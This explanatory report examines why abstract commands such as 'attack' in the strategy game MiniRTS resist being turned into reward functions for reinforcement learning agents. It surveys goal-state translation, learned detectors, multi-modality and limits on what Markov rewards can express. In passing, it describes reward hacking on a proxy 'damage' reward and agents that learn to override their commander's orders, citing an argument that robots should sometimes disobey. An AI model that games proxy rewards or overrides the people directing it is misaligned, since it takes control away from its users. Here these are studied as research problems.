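# Why abstract human commands are hard to turn into reward functions for game-playing reinforcement learning agents

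## What is a reward function, and what does a command ask of a game-playing agent?

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, by trial and error. The agent acts and receives a number, the reward, that scores the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the agent so that its later behaviour earns higher rewards. Games suit this method because they usually already have a score, such as a point for winning. Most game-playing agents don't take commands, but a person whose agent plays on their behalf may want to steer it during the game with short commands such as "attack", "retreat" or "build an archer". To train such an agent by reward alone, its designer needs a score for obeying as well as one for winning.

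Xu, Wang and Wu (2022) pointed out in *Grounded Reinforcement Learning* that this second score is hard to write down when a command is abstract, meaning that it names a kind of behaviour without specifying which actions or end state would satisfy it. For example, "attack" is much harder to score than "build an archer".

### What the reward does

Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, sets out the standard model. At each time step, the environment is in some state *s*, which in a strategy game includes the position and health of every unit and the stock of resources. The agent picks an action *a*, the environment moves to a new state, and a reward function *R*(*s*, *a*) returns a number called the reward. The agent picks actions using its policy, π(*a* | *s*), which gives the probability of action *a* in state *s*. In the agents discussed here, the policy is a neural network, and training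 changes its weights.

Training tries to raise the return, which is the sum of the rewards from the present step onwards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. In Murphy's example, with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts as 0.86 if it is 15 steps away and 0.84 if it is 17 steps away, so the agent does slightly better by earning it sooner. The best policy is by definition the one with the highest expected return, averaged over chance and the opponent's possible actions.

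The designer's intentions are not part of that definition. Two policies with the same expected return count as equally good, even if they look very different to a spectator. If a policy the designer would hate has a higher expected return than the one she had in mind, training pushes the agent towards the policy she would hate. She can influence training in other ways, such as by choosing the initial network, but the reward function is all she tells the algorithm about the goal.

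The reward hypothesis is the claim that every goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of some reward. Murphy remarks that its truth depends on what one means by goals. Even if it is true, it implies only that a suitable reward function exists for a command such as "attack", without showing how to write it.

### MiniRTS

The running example is MiniRTS, a simplified real-time strategy game. In real-time strategy games, such as StarCraft, two sides gather resources, raise armies and fight without taking turns. This report uses the version of MiniRTS that Hu, Gong and colleagues built in *Hierarchical Decision Making by Generating and Following Natural Language Instructions* (2019) and released with records of people playing it. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (2021) describes a typical game, in which players first gather resources, then construct buildings that produce specialised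 units, and finally attack the opponent's base.

The map is a 32-by-32 grid, new for every game. Each side begins with a town hall and three peasants, who mine resources and put up buildings. There are seven types of army unit, including the peasant, and their strengths follow a rock-paper-scissors pattern: swordmen beat spearmen, spearmen beat cavalry, and cavalry beat swordmen. Only archers and guard towers can hit a dragon, and catapults knock down buildings. So the right army depends on the enemy's army, which the player often cannot see. A "fog of war" hides regions the player has not visited and enemy units that are out of sight.

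Because of the fog, the policy has to work from an observation *o* instead of the full state *s*. Ideally it would use the entire history of observations, since an enemy unit that has walked out of sight still exists. That quickly becomes impractical, so designers use a summary of the past.

A player wins by killing every enemy unit or by destroying the enemy's town hall. In the set-up that Xu and colleagues used, according to the supplement to *Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, the agent receives +1 at the end of a game it wins, −1 at the end of a game it loses, and 0 at every other step, with a limit of 256 steps per game. This is the game reward. (Hu and colleagues gave 1 for a win and 0 otherwise, which expresses nearly the same wish.)

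The game reward takes almost no effort to write because the game program must determine the winner anyway. Learning from it is harder, since the agent must direct many units at every step but receives the result only once. With the discount factor of 0.999 that Xu and colleagues used in training, a win 150 steps away still counts as about 0.86 at the start. The signal therefore reaches the opening moves, but it doesn't show which moves led to the win. This makes it difficult to search for a good policy, but the reward itself is right, because a policy that scores higher on it wins more.

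### Adding a command

To make an agent that can follow commands, the designer gives its policy the command as a second input. This command-conditioned policy, π(*a* | *o*, *c*), gives the probability of action *a* given observation *o* and command *c*. Xu and colleagues turned the text of the command into a list of numbers that the network can process. They reserved a special value for "no command", which makes the policy act as an ordinary player.

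Adding the command *c* as an input does not make the agent obey it, because the game reward does not depend on *c*. A policy that wins receives +1 even if it ignores every command, and it receives −1 if it faithfully carries out an order that loses the game. For the command to affect the reward, the designer needs a function *R*(*s*, *a*, *c*), here called the command reward, that can score the same action in the same state differently depending on what the person said.

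Some commands are easy to turn into a reward function. Murphy gives the textbook form, in which the reward is 1 if the agent has reached the goal state and 0 otherwise. A good example is BabyAI, a research platform that Chevalier-Boisvert, Bahdanau and colleagues (2018) built around a grid of rooms containing balls, boxes, keys and doors in various colours. If the command is "go to the red box", the program can check for success by comparing the stored positions of the agent and the red box. In the basic version of this task, success earns a reward of 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken ÷ steps allowed) and failure earns 0, according to documentation from the Farama Foundation, which hosts the environments. An agent that reaches the box in half the allowed steps earns 0.55.

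In BabyAI, a component that Chevalier-Boisvert and colleagues call the verifier automatically checks whether an agent has carried out an instruction, even though the language has about 2.48 × 10¹⁹ possible instructions. An instruction may have several correct outcomes, so an agent told to "go to a red door" succeeds at any red door. The checking is possible because the platform's makers designed the language and its meaning together, using objects and relations that the program already tracks.

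In MiniRTS, "attack" is the name of a low-level action as well as a command that a player can type. To perform the action, the agent selects one of its units and the identity number of one enemy unit, and a program can easily check whether this happened. If a single peasant hits a guard tower while the rest of the army stands still, the action has occurred, but few players who had typed "attack" would be satisfied. According to the supplement, commands of this type usually tell the agent to attack enemy units without necessarily specifying which ones. They also don't specify how many units should attack or for how long.

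Many MiniRTS commands are as easy to check as any in BabyAI. When Hu and colleagues screened new players for their data collection, they used pattern-matching scripts to check whether each player's actions fitted the instruction. For "build a barrack", for example, the script looks for the corresponding build action. A single game can therefore contain both commands that are easy to check and commands that are not.

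### People giving orders to people

Since no formula for obeying "attack" was available, it was natural to look at what people do when they hear it. Hu and colleagues paired up human players against a scripted opponent. One player, the commander, planned the strategy and typed instructions in free-form English but could not control the units. The other, the executor, moved the units. Both saw the same part of the map. The executor's job was to carry out the current instruction, not to try to win, and the commander could send a warning if the executor strayed from it. The records are useful here because the executor was supposed to follow even a foolish order.

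Abstract commands were common. The most frequent instruction was "Attack.", which commanders sent 527 times, and "Retreat." came fourth with 323. But most instructions occurred only once or a few times. Hu and colleagues counted 50,669 different wordings among 76,045 instructions, and some were intricate, such as an order to send all but one of the peasants to mine.

Xu and colleagues reprocessed the same records and got somewhat different totals, which they attribute to the original processing script never having been released. Their figures are the ones that apply to the experiments in later sections.

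| | Hu and colleagues | Xu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Commands | 76,045 | 63,285 |
| Commands per game | 14.1 | 13.7 |
| Human win rate | 58.6% | 47.2% |

The games in the second column last 151.7 steps on average, so a command stays in force for about 11 steps. Obedience is hard to score one action at a time, because the agent may spend the first few steps after "attack" only walking.

The gap in win rates is larger than one would expect from a change of script. Xu and colleagues' training and validation sets add up to 4,604 games, against 5,392 in the original count. Even if every missing game had been a win, the remaining games would still have a win rate of about 51%, so something else must differ between the two counts. Either way, these teams lost a large share of their games, and Xu and colleagues stress that the scripts that beat them were much weaker than the game's default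 opponent. The games are not examples of expert play, even allowing for the set-up. The person moving the units had instructions not to play for the win, and Hu and colleagues used players' records to decide whom to move up to stronger opponents.

### The dying unit and the needless retreat

Xu and colleagues illustrate the consequences with two moments from MiniRTS. In the first, the commander orders "attack" and the executor attacks an enemy unit at full health, even though another is close to death and finishing it off would clearly have been better. Both choices count as attacking, but the executor picked the worse one, and an agent that copies the executor will pick it too.

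In the second, hardly any enemy units are left, and one more "attack" would win the game. The commander orders "retreat" instead, perhaps because the fog hides how weak the enemy is, or because of human bias. Xu and colleagues hold that an obedient executor should still break off the fight and pull the units back.

The game reward encourages the agent to obey in the first case, because killing the dying unit helps to win and is also a good way to follow the command, but it discourages obedience in the second. An agent trained only to win would learn to disregard the commander when the commander is wrong, and the commander could not tell this agent from one that doesn't listen.

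Xu and colleagues named this problem Grounded Reinforcement Learning, where "grounding" means tying language to things and behaviour in an environment. The goal is to train an agent that wins as often as it can while following whatever command the person gives, even a poor one, so it should retreat when told to retreat. The agent can learn from the game's reward and a set of imperfect human records, but the commands come with no reward of their own. Within the limits of a command, the agent should play better than the people it learned from. When told to attack, for example, it should target the dying unit, which the human executor failed to do.

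Xu and colleagues acknowledge a debate about whether robots should be fully obedient, and they argue for obedience only in restricted settings such as video games, where they see no worse social effects than from other training methods. This seems reasonable for games, since a player who gives an order presumably wants it carried out. Xu and colleagues wrote obedience as a constraint on the policy and trained the agent to meet it with RED, an algorithm that alternates reinforcement learning with imitation.

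### Doing without a command reward

The simplest form of imitation is behaviour cloning, which trains the policy to predict the human's action from the observation and the command. It needs no reward. Inverse reinforcement learning instead infers a reward function for which the human's behaviour would be roughly optimal, then trains an agent on that function. Murphy points out that infinitely many reward functions fit any behaviour, so the method needs a further principle to choose among them.

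Both approaches depend on the quality of the demonstrations. Xu and colleagues explain that the demonstrations are usually assumed to be optimal in two ways: each recorded action is the best way to carry out its command, and each command is the best one for the game. The executor who ignored the dying unit violates the first assumption, and the commander who called the retreat violates the second.

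The remaining option is a proxy reward, which rewards something measurable in place of obedience. For "attack", it might be the damage that the agent's units deal in the twenty steps after the command. A reward is misspecified if it departs from what the designer wants, and an agent is reward hacking if it earns a high score on such a reward through behaviour the designer did not want. In Murphy's example, a soccer-playing agent that gets an extra reward for touching the ball might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win the match. Similarly, an agent rewarded for damage could throw its whole army at the nearest guard tower every time the player types "attack".

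## Why is there no ready test of whether "attack" was obeyed?

To check a command automatically, a program needs an exact statement of what the command requires. A player who types "attack" has supplied very little of that statement. At least six things remain open:

- which units go: the whole army, only the cavalry, or the peasants too
- which enemy they target: the nearest unit, the weakest one, a guard tower or the town hall
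- which route they take, and whether they wait for each other on the way
- how long they keep fighting if the fight goes badly
- how many losses are acceptable
- when the command counts as finished

Commanders sometimes specified part of what "attack" leaves open. The instructions that Hu and colleagues collected include "Attack with cavalry", "Attack town hall" and "Attack archers, then peasants", and commanders typed "Keep attacking" 43 times. But none of the hundred most frequent instructions mentions a route or acceptable losses.

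It is not even clear when the command ends. Scoring "attack" only until the next command arrives could stop too early, because a player who types "attack" and then "build a dragon" presumably wants the army to go on fighting. When Hu and colleagues trained a neural network to act as the executor, they gave it the five most recent instructions, because some units may still be carrying out an older one. With only the current instruction, its win rate against a model that imitates people without using instructions fell from 57.9% to 52.9%.

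Human executors could use common sense and, when that failed, ask the commander what was meant. None of the seven action types available to an agent in MiniRTS lets it ask a question.

### Three tests on one position

In an invented example, the commander types "attack" when the player has four cavalry and a catapult in the middle of the map. Three enemy swordmen, one of them close to death, stand in the open to the south. The enemy's town hall and a guard tower lie to the north, behind a river whose only crossing is some way to the east.

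At least two plans make sense. The cavalry can ride south, since cavalry beat swordmen, or the army can take the catapult over the crossing and batter the town hall, which would win the game. A designer might write these three tests, each covering the next 20 steps.

| Test | Sensible attack that fails | Poor attack that passes |
|---|---|---|
| The agent issues at least ten attack actions | Each cavalry unit gets one order to attack a swordman and carries it out, for a total of four attack actions | The cavalry get a new target at every step and spend their time riding back and forth |
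| The army removes at least as much health as one fresh swordman has | The army heads for the crossing to besiege the town hall, and the catapult's first shot lands on step 25 | The cavalry spread their blows over the two healthy swordmen, kill neither, and die |
| The army's average distance to the enemy town hall falls by at least five cells | The cavalry ride south and kill all three swordmen | The army walks up to the town hall and stands idle within range of the tower |

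The action count is unreliable because MiniRTS has a "continue" action, which tells a unit to carry on with its previous order. A well-run attack may need very few new orders, so the count mostly measures how often the agent repeats its orders.

A worse flaw of the damage test is that it gives almost no credit for killing the dying swordman, which takes an enemy out of the fight but removes only a few points of health. Hitting a healthy swordman earns much more, so in Xu and colleagues' example of the dying unit, the test would give the human executor's mistake the higher score.

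Combining the tests doesn't help much. If the agent must pass all three, the ride south still fails, because it takes the army away from the enemy's base. If passing any one is enough, all three poor attacks count as obedience. The right weights for a weighted sum depend on the position, because distance to the town hall matters in a siege but not in a fight with units in the open. A test could first work out which attacks are sensible in the position, but a program that can do this would already have to encode a good deal about how to play MiniRTS.

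A good test may still be possible. The designer can also choose one meaning of "attack", perhaps by renaming the command OFFENSE and defining it with a numerical criterion. Obedience can then be checked exactly, but only against the designer's definition, which may differ from what a player means by "attack".

### From "stop" to "attack"

Other commands leave less open to interpretation. Xu and colleagues used keywords to sort the most common commands into attack, defend, build, mine and stop. The sorting is rough, since their rule would count "Use that one to scout and don't stop", an instruction in Hu and colleagues' sample, as a "stop" command. Even so, the bare commands can be ranked fairly clearly by how much they leave open to interpretation.

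"Stop" leaves the least to interpretation. A program can check that the units have stopped what they were doing, and the main doubt is which units the player meant. "Mine" is nearly as simple, because only peasants can mine, although the player hasn't said which peasants or which resource. "Build an archer" or "build a barracks" specifies the result, but for a building the agent still has to choose a peasant, a moment and any available site on the map. That choice of site gives the agent many more options than "mine" does, so "build" comes after it, though one could argue for the reverse order because building has a clear end and mining doesn't.

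The difficulty grows with "defend" commands. According to Xu and colleagues, these typically ask the agent to fight invading units, usually without further detail. Unlike "defend", "attack" doesn't even narrow down the enemy or the part of the map.

Xu and colleagues' experiments fit this order at its two ends. They compared how well a policy trained with their RED algorithm and one trained only by behaviour cloning predicted human actions in games kept out of training. The RED policy departed most from the human actions under "attack" and "defend", and followed them under "mine" and "stop". They believe the departures are improvements in play. The evidence about openness is indirect, because the policy may also have departed most where the human players were weakest.

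### Turning a command into a goal state

The most direct way to make a command checkable is to translate it into a test on the state of the world. *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions* (MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman et al., 2015) did this for robots. Its system learned from demonstrations of commands to turn English into reward functions instead of fixed sequences of actions. The robot could find its own way to earn the reward, so the learned model carried over to new environments and to a robot with different actions.

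*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) explains that these rewards consist of statements that are either true or false in a given state. For "Take the block to the blue room", the statement is *blockInRoom*, which a program checks by looking up the block's location. The statement serves as both the reward and the signal that the task is over. The translation first produces a template containing "the room that is blue", and a separate step finds the actual room, so the same template still works if someone swaps the colours of the rooms.

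"Build a barracks" fits this scheme well. The program can note how many barracks the player has when the command arrives, then give the reward and end the command when that number goes up by one. The test needs only this count, which is in the game's records. The player may care where the barracks stands, but a badly placed one still satisfies the command.

It is hard to find such a fact for "attack". If the test is whether an enemy unit has died, it could be passed while the player's army does nothing, because an enemy swordman might wander into range of the player's guard tower and be killed. An army that fights for thirty steps without killing anyone has attacked but would fail the test. Two battered armies in the middle of the map could be the result of an attack or of a botched retreat. The final state is weak evidence of whether the command was obeyed, because the player asked for a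 way of acting over time.

Xu and colleagues also measured obedience directly for building commands, but had no such measure for "attack" and relied on win rates and human votes instead. In the building test, they told each policy to build a particular type of army unit at the start of a game and checked whether the unit existed within 30 steps. RED's success rate ranged from 88.8% for dragons to 98.8% for cavalry. The policy they had trained purely to win, which they class as ignoring commands, still scored between 81.8% and 98.9%. They think this is because it began as a copy of human executors and kept a weak tendency to follow commands. A high score on commands that are easy to check may therefore be poor evidence that a policy obeys the others.

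A command can cover many steps and still be easy to check, so being high-level doesn't quite explain why "attack" is hard to test. Arumugam and colleagues built a system for commands at several levels, which they illustrate with forklift commands ranging from "Grab a pallet" down to "Tilt back a little bit". In their simulated world, "Bring the chair to the blue room" belongs to the highest level, yet it has an exact end state.

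"Attack" also falls between the two types of command distinguished in *A Tale of Two DRAGGNs*, by Karamcheti, Williams and colleagues. Goal-oriented commands, such as "go to the kitchen", specify where the robot should end up. Action-oriented commands, such as "take three steps to the left", specify the movements themselves. A reward function suits a goal but is awkward for an exact series of movements, because each possible series would need its own function. Their system therefore classifies each command by type, then produces either a reward function or a series of actions. The best version interpreted 94.7% of test commands correctly, compared with 80.0% for the earlier model from Arumugam and colleagues.

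"Attack" specifies neither an end state nor a series of movements. Karamcheti and colleagues assume that the designer knows every possible reward function in advance. Their system chooses between two templates, one for the agent being in a room and one for a block being in a room, and then fills in the room. It can learn that "put" and "take" correspond to the same template, but it can't create a new one, and "attack" has no template.

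### Learning the test from examples

Perhaps a neural network could learn to recognize when a command has been fulfilled. Waytowich, Barton and colleagues (2019) tried this in *Grounding Natural Language Commands to StarCraft II Game States*. They used BuildMarines, a small practice scenario in which the player must produce as many marines, a type of soldier, as possible. The game gives a reward only when a marine appears, and they wanted to reward the agent along the way for following commands such as "build a supply depot".

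The network converts each command and each game state into a list of 256 numbers, which represents a point in a shared space. Training moves a command and a state closer together if the state fulfils the command and farther apart if it doesn't. After training, a distance below 0.5 counts as a match.

Training it required thousands of game states, each labelled with the command it fulfilled, if any. An agent acted at random to produce the states, and handwritten rules labelled them. For "build a supply depot", the rule counts the on-screen pixels that belong to supply depots and marks the command as fulfilled when that number rises. The data contained 50,000 matching state-command pairs for five commands, 50,000 mismatched pairs, and 50,000 states that fulfilled none of the commands.

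The network reached 95.6% accuracy on its training data and 80.4% on data it had not seen. The second figure is less impressive because a program that always answered "no match" would score about 67%, assuming that states that fulfil no command count as mismatches and that the test data have the same mix.

A bigger obstacle than accuracy for "attack" is that the network learned to reproduce tests people had already written, all for commands to produce things. Waytowich and colleagues acknowledge that such tests can't always be written by hand. They suggest having people play or watch games and mark when each instruction has been reached, which takes a great deal of labour. For "attack", the markers would also have to agree on when the command has been carried out. The earlier 2019 work trained only the matching network, not an agent. *A Narration-based Reward Shaping Approach using Grounded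 Natural Language Commands* (2019), a follow-up on training agents with such commands, kept to the same practice scenario.

*Ground-Compose-Reinforce* (2025) describes a method that needs no hand-built success detectors or reward functions. It uses a limited dataset to learn to recognize when basic statements about the world are true, then combines these statements into new tasks. This would help a designer who can't program a detector for each statement, but she would still have to work out which combination of statements amounts to an attack.

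### Goals and constraints in Risk

A translation could produce a set of priorities instead of a pass-or-fail test. *A Computational Interface to Translate Strategic Intent from Unstructured Language* (Tambwekar, Dodeja and colleagues, 2023) did this for the board game Risk, in which players place troops on territories and fight for control of the map. Participants placed 14 troops and described their strategy in writing. They also rated six preset goals from −100 to 100 and chose up to eight constraints, such as keeping troops on a particular continent. This produced 1,053 examples from 230 people.

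Tambwekar and colleagues then trained a 125-million-parameter language model to predict the ratings and constraints from the description and the troop placement. It outperformed the average human interpreter and ChatGPT, which they tested on 30 examples. So a fairly small model can infer much of what a player wants when the player describes it in ordinary prose.

One of the six goals, "maximize battles", comes close to "attack". A rating of 100 means the player wants to fight as often as possible, and −100 means as rarely as possible. The rating can therefore express degrees of aggression, which a goal state misses. But an agent that maximised the number of battles could pick many pointless ones, much like the cavalry that pass the action count by changing targets at every step. The rating doesn't specify which battles are worth fighting or what losses are acceptable.

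The players in this study also provided much more information than a MiniRTS commander does. Their descriptions averaged 99 words, compared with the single word "attack", and they supplied the ratings and constraints that the model learned to predict. The model produces a specification, which another program would still have to turn into play. Constraints about where troops stand are easy to check on a Risk board, but the model can translate the descriptions only because someone chose the six goals and 190 possible constraints beforehand.

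### The order or its purpose

Tambwekar and colleagues borrow the idea of "commander's intent" from fields such as the military and search and rescue. A leader explains the goal and what would count as success, so that subordinates can act sensibly without constant instruction. On this view, a reward for obedience should capture the commander's purpose. One would normally assume that purpose is to win, but Xu and colleagues want the agent to follow the order even when doing so works against winning.

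In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli and colleagues (2017) make the case for inferring purpose. They accept that a coffee robot that doesn't listen to orders won't sell well, and that a powerful system that disobeys could do serious damage. In their model, the robot can't see a person's preferences directly, so it estimates them from the orders it receives. It then does what it thinks the person would prefer, which may differ from the latest order. But if it models those preferences perfectly, it can always do better for the person than a robot that obeys blindly. They conclude that, in the long term, robots should decide intelligently when to obey.

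This argument applies to the needless retreat in MiniRTS. If the commander wants to win, an agent that keeps attacking gives him what he wants. But the agent has no better view of the map than he does, so any advantage over him would have to come from better judgement.

The commander may want something besides winning, such as to save a dragon he is fond of, prolong a close game, or see what happens. An agent that models him as caring only about the result leaves these preferences out. Milli and colleagues found that a robot whose model lacks relevant features obeys less than it should. A robot whose model has extra, irrelevant features is more obedient, but still serves the person better than a blindly obedient one would. They therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

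They also propose treating disobedience to the first order as a sign that the robot's model may be missing something. A robot that chooses the preferences that best explain the orders so far should nearly always obey the first one, because it has no others to explain. An agent in MiniRTS would show this sign if it assumed that the player only wants to win and so rejected a first order to "retreat".

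In a game, these considerations favour strict obedience. Obeying a mistaken "retreat" loses the player one game, while overruling it takes away the control he wanted when he typed the command. This reasoning is weaker where a bad order could hurt someone.

Requiring strict obedience still doesn't provide a test, because the word "attack" specifies so little. Xu and colleagues say the agent should target the dying unit, but nothing in the word picks out that unit, so they are relying on the purpose of winning. In effect, they hold that the agent may use that purpose to fill in what the commander left open, but not to cancel the order.

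Suppose the agent responds to "attack" by spending 40 steps gathering a larger army, because a later attack is more likely to succeed. It is hard to tell whether the agent is choosing the units and timing, which the commander left open, or ignoring him. Commanders usually type about one command every 11 steps, so he will have typed three more before the army moves.

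## What goes wrong when many different behaviours count as obeying?

The command "attack" is so unspecific that many behaviours obey it, including some that look nothing alike. Suppose the player's army is at the bottom of the map, the enemy's base is at the top, and a river runs down the middle. The army can march up the left bank or the right bank, but it gets stuck at the water if it heads straight up the middle.

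This is multi-modal behaviour, in which valid behaviour falls into separate clusters, called modes, with poor behaviour between them. (The term does not refer here to combining images and text.) *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning* (Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) formally defines behaviour in imitation learning as multi-modal at a given observation if the demonstrators' actions fall into two or more sets with a gap between them. This definition requires only that no demonstrator acts in the gap, whereas in the river example acting there is also a mistake.

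When many different behaviours count as obeying a command, four difficulties arise. Simple learners average the behaviours, ordinary rewards can't express some sets of acceptable behaviour, training tends to drop all the behaviours but one, and the preferences of judges who favour different behaviours can cancel out.

### Averaging the two banks

Let *x* be the army's position across the map, with −1 for the left bank, 0 for the river and 1 for the right bank. Suppose the designer uses a linear reward, *R*(*x*) = *wx* + *b*. The left bank scores *b* − *w*, the right bank *b* + *w*, and the river *b*, which is the mean of the other two. Two numbers can't both be larger than their mean, so no choice of *w* and *b* ranks both banks above the river. If *w* is 0, all three positions score the same, and otherwise one bank scores highest and the river second.

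This case is easy to fix. The reward *R*(*x*) = *x*² gives the three positions scores of 1, 0 and 1, and a separate weight for each position would also work. A neural network can learn such a function from *x* alone, given suitable data. The problem is therefore the linear model, but linear models are common in this field. *Learning Multimodal Rewards from Rankings* (Myers, Bıyık and colleagues, 2021), for example, assumes that each reward is a weighted sum of known features. Under that assumption, the designer has to think of including *x*² as a feature beforehand.

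Imitation can fail in the same way. Suppose half the human executors went left and half went right, and a policy learns to output a single position *a* by minimising its squared error. Its average error is

½(*a* + 1)² + ½(*a* − 1)² = *a*² + 1,

which is smallest at *a* = 0. The policy steers into the river, although nobody in the data did so. If 70% of the executors had gone right, the best output would be 0.4, which is still between the banks. Datres and colleagues point out that a policy that outputs a single bell curve has the same problem, because the best-fitting curve is centred on the mean.

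A policy avoids this if it outputs a probability for each option, such as 50% left, 0% river and 50% right, and then samples one. This approach suits target selection in MiniRTS, where an attack action picks one enemy unit from a list. But sampling again at every step can make the army switch back and forth between left and right. Ten independent 50/50 samples all give the same direction only once in 512 tries on average. The policy therefore needs the army's earlier direction as an input, or it needs to choose several steps at once, as many recent robot policies do.

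When the options form a continuous range, designers can use a generative model, which produces varied actions from random noise. Datres and colleagues show that these models can lose modes too. One family of models represents the choice of mode in a hidden code. This code must carry at least one bit of information about the action to recover two equally likely modes without error. Training usually includes a penalty that limits this information, and a strong enough penalty removes the bit needed to tell the modes apart.

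Another family of models, which includes diffusion models, turns noise into actions through a map that is usually smooth. In the river example, the map has to rise from −1 to 1 somewhere. If the noise follows a standard bell curve and the map's slope can't exceed 10, the rise spans at least 0.2 units of noise. If the rise is in the centre, about 8% of draws fall within it and send the army towards the water. A slope of 100 would reduce this to 0.8%.

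It is unclear how much this matters in practice. Datres and colleagues found little multi-modality in standard robot simulation benchmarks, and policies that output a single action remained competitive. For "attack" in MiniRTS, it depends on how often human executors took clearly different routes from similar positions.

### Two squads that must agree

More flexible models fix the averaging problem, but some tasks cannot be expressed by any ordinary reward. Ordinary rewards are Markov, meaning that they depend only on the current state and action (and sometimes the next state), not on what happened earlier.

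Suppose two squads reach separate forks, one after the other, and the commander wants the army to stay together, so both squads must go left or both must go right. The state at the second fork does not record what the first squad did. Let the first squad earn *l*₁ for going left and *r*₁ for going right, and let the second earn *l*₂ or *r*₂, with any discount already included.

| Plan | Total reward |
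|---|---|
| Both left | *l*₁ + *l*₂ |
| Both right | *r*₁ + *r*₂ |
| First left, second right | *l*₁ + *r*₂ |
| First right, second left | *r*₁ + *l*₂ |

The total rewards of the two acceptable plans add up to the same number as those of the two split plans. If both acceptable plans earn the highest possible total, *V*, then the split plans' totals add up to 2*V*. Neither can earn more than *V*, so each earns exactly *V*, and splitting the army is optimal too. Letting the acceptable plans earn different amounts doesn't help, because they still can't both earn more than both split plans.

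Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021), in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, use a mirrored version of this example, in which the agent must choose different actions in the two states. They consider three ways to describe a task:

- a set of acceptable policies, which should all have the same, highest expected return, with every other policy below them
- an ordering of policies from better to worse, which may leave some pairs unranked
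- a similar ordering of trajectories, which are sequences of states and actions

They prove that for each type of task, there is at least one environment and task that no Markov reward captures. Another of their examples is the task "always move in the same direction" on a grid. In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) informally restate the result for acceptable policies as though every finite environment contained such a task. That is too strong, because in an environment with a single state, a reward of 1 for each acceptable action and 0 for the rest captures any set of acceptable policies.

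Abel and colleagues found inexpressible tasks in nearly every setting they tested. They drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and checked whether a suitable reward existed for each set. The share of sets with a suitable reward fell as the policies in a set became more different from one another. This is a problem for multi-modal commands, whose acceptable policies differ a lot.

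The test either finds a suitable reward or determines that none exists, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. But it requires a complete model of the environment and the set of acceptable policies, and for "attack" the designer doesn't have that set.

### Giving the reward a memory

A simple reply to the two-squads example is to add the first squad's choice to the state. The designer can then give a reward of 1 at the second fork if the second squad makes the same choice and 0 if it doesn't. In MiniRTS, the state already includes every unit's position, so the reward function could often just use the first squad's position. If the agent orders both squads in the same step, the reward function can score the pair of orders directly.

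So the theorem is less of a problem for "attack" than it first appears. It matters more for commands such as "attack again, but from the other side", where obedience depends on which side the agent attacked from before, and the current state may no longer show that.

A reward machine handles such cases. It is a small automaton that changes its internal state when certain events happen and gives rewards as it does so. For the squads, it would need internal states for "no choice yet", "first squad went left" and "first squad went right". *Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (2025) explains that this memory turns a history-dependent reward into an ordinary one, so standard training algorithms work again. For this to work, the agent has to see the machine's internal state as well as the game.

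*RM-VLM* (Parac and Ardon, 2026) shows how much a reward machine can help. In one task, the agent had to visit a red triangle, then a green one, then a blue one, in a grid world whose images don't show which triangles it has already visited. A vision-language model, which takes images and text as input, detected what was happening in each image, and the reward machine kept track of progress. The trained agents succeeded in every test episode. The best of three methods without a reward machine succeeded in 31%, even though its policy had memory.

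Experts wrote the machines used in these training runs. In a separate test, a language model wrote a machine equivalent to the experts' version in 114 of 120 attempts.

The results were worse when the labels were unreliable. On a task of closing a drawer and a window and then locking both, the success rate was 53% with the model's labels and 97% with the true labels. Parac and Ardon also note that reward machines can't express tasks that involve counting, because they have a finite number of internal states. An agent ordered to answer every enemy raid with a raid of its own would need to count unanswered raids, which a finite machine can do only up to a fixed limit.

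Memory doesn't supply the missing test for "attack", though, because someone must still decide which events the machine should react to.

Skalse and Abate (2024) note in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* that any single deterministic policy that ignores history is optimal under some Markov reward. A designer who is happy with one particular way of attacking can therefore avoid the expressibility problem. But training rarely finds the optimal policy in a complex environment, so Skalse and Abate argue that a reward should also rank imperfect policies correctly.

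That is much harder when there are several objectives. They prove that a single Markov reward can reproduce a ranking based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. Suppose obedience and winning each had a reward. Neither "obey first, then win if you can" nor "win as often as possible while obeying at least this much" is a weighted sum, so one reward can't express either, except in trivial cases. This somewhat supports Xu and colleagues' decision to make obedience a constraint instead of a bonus. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) identifies a condition under which preferences need a two-number reward, with the first number taking priority.

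Abel and Ho also review a 2023 result by Bowling and colleagues, which shows that a Markov reward can represent a set of preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy the four standard axioms of expected utility theory and a fifth axiom about time. In *On The Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Subramani, Williams and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating an objective, including reward machines, and found none that was both more expressive than the rest and easy to optimise with current techniques.

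### Settling on one bank

Suppose the designer finds a reward that gives 1 for either bank and 0 for the river. An agent earns 1 on average whether it always goes left, always goes right or tosses a coin, so maximising the reward gives it no reason to keep both modes.

Losing a mode is often harmless. A player who types "attack" will probably be satisfied with a competent attack up the left bank. The loss becomes a problem if the opponent learns to wait on the left, if the player then types "attack on the right" and the agent hasn't practised that recently, or if the agent settled on the left bank only because of a small quirk in the reward.

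A common way to keep some variety is to add an entropy bonus, which rewards the policy for spreading its choices. The temperature *T* sets the weight of the bonus. For a single choice with rewards *R*, the best policy picks each option with probability proportional to exp(*R*/*T*). The table shows these probabilities when the reward is 1.0 for the left bank, 0.9 for the right bank and 0 for the river.

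| Temperature | Left | Right | River | Effective number of modes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 44% | 40% | 16% | 2.0 |
| 0.1 | 73% | 27% | 0.003% | 1.8 |
| 0.01 | 99.995% | 0.005% | practically 0 | 1.0 |

At *T* = 0.1, the left bank is e¹ ≈ 2.7 times as likely as the right. At *T* = 0.01 the ratio is e¹⁰, so the army goes right about once in 22,000 attacks. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves that a bonus of this kind leaves every action with some probability, but a probability this small is no use to a player. Raising the temperature to 1 makes the army go right often again, but it also sends the army into the river in one attack out of six.

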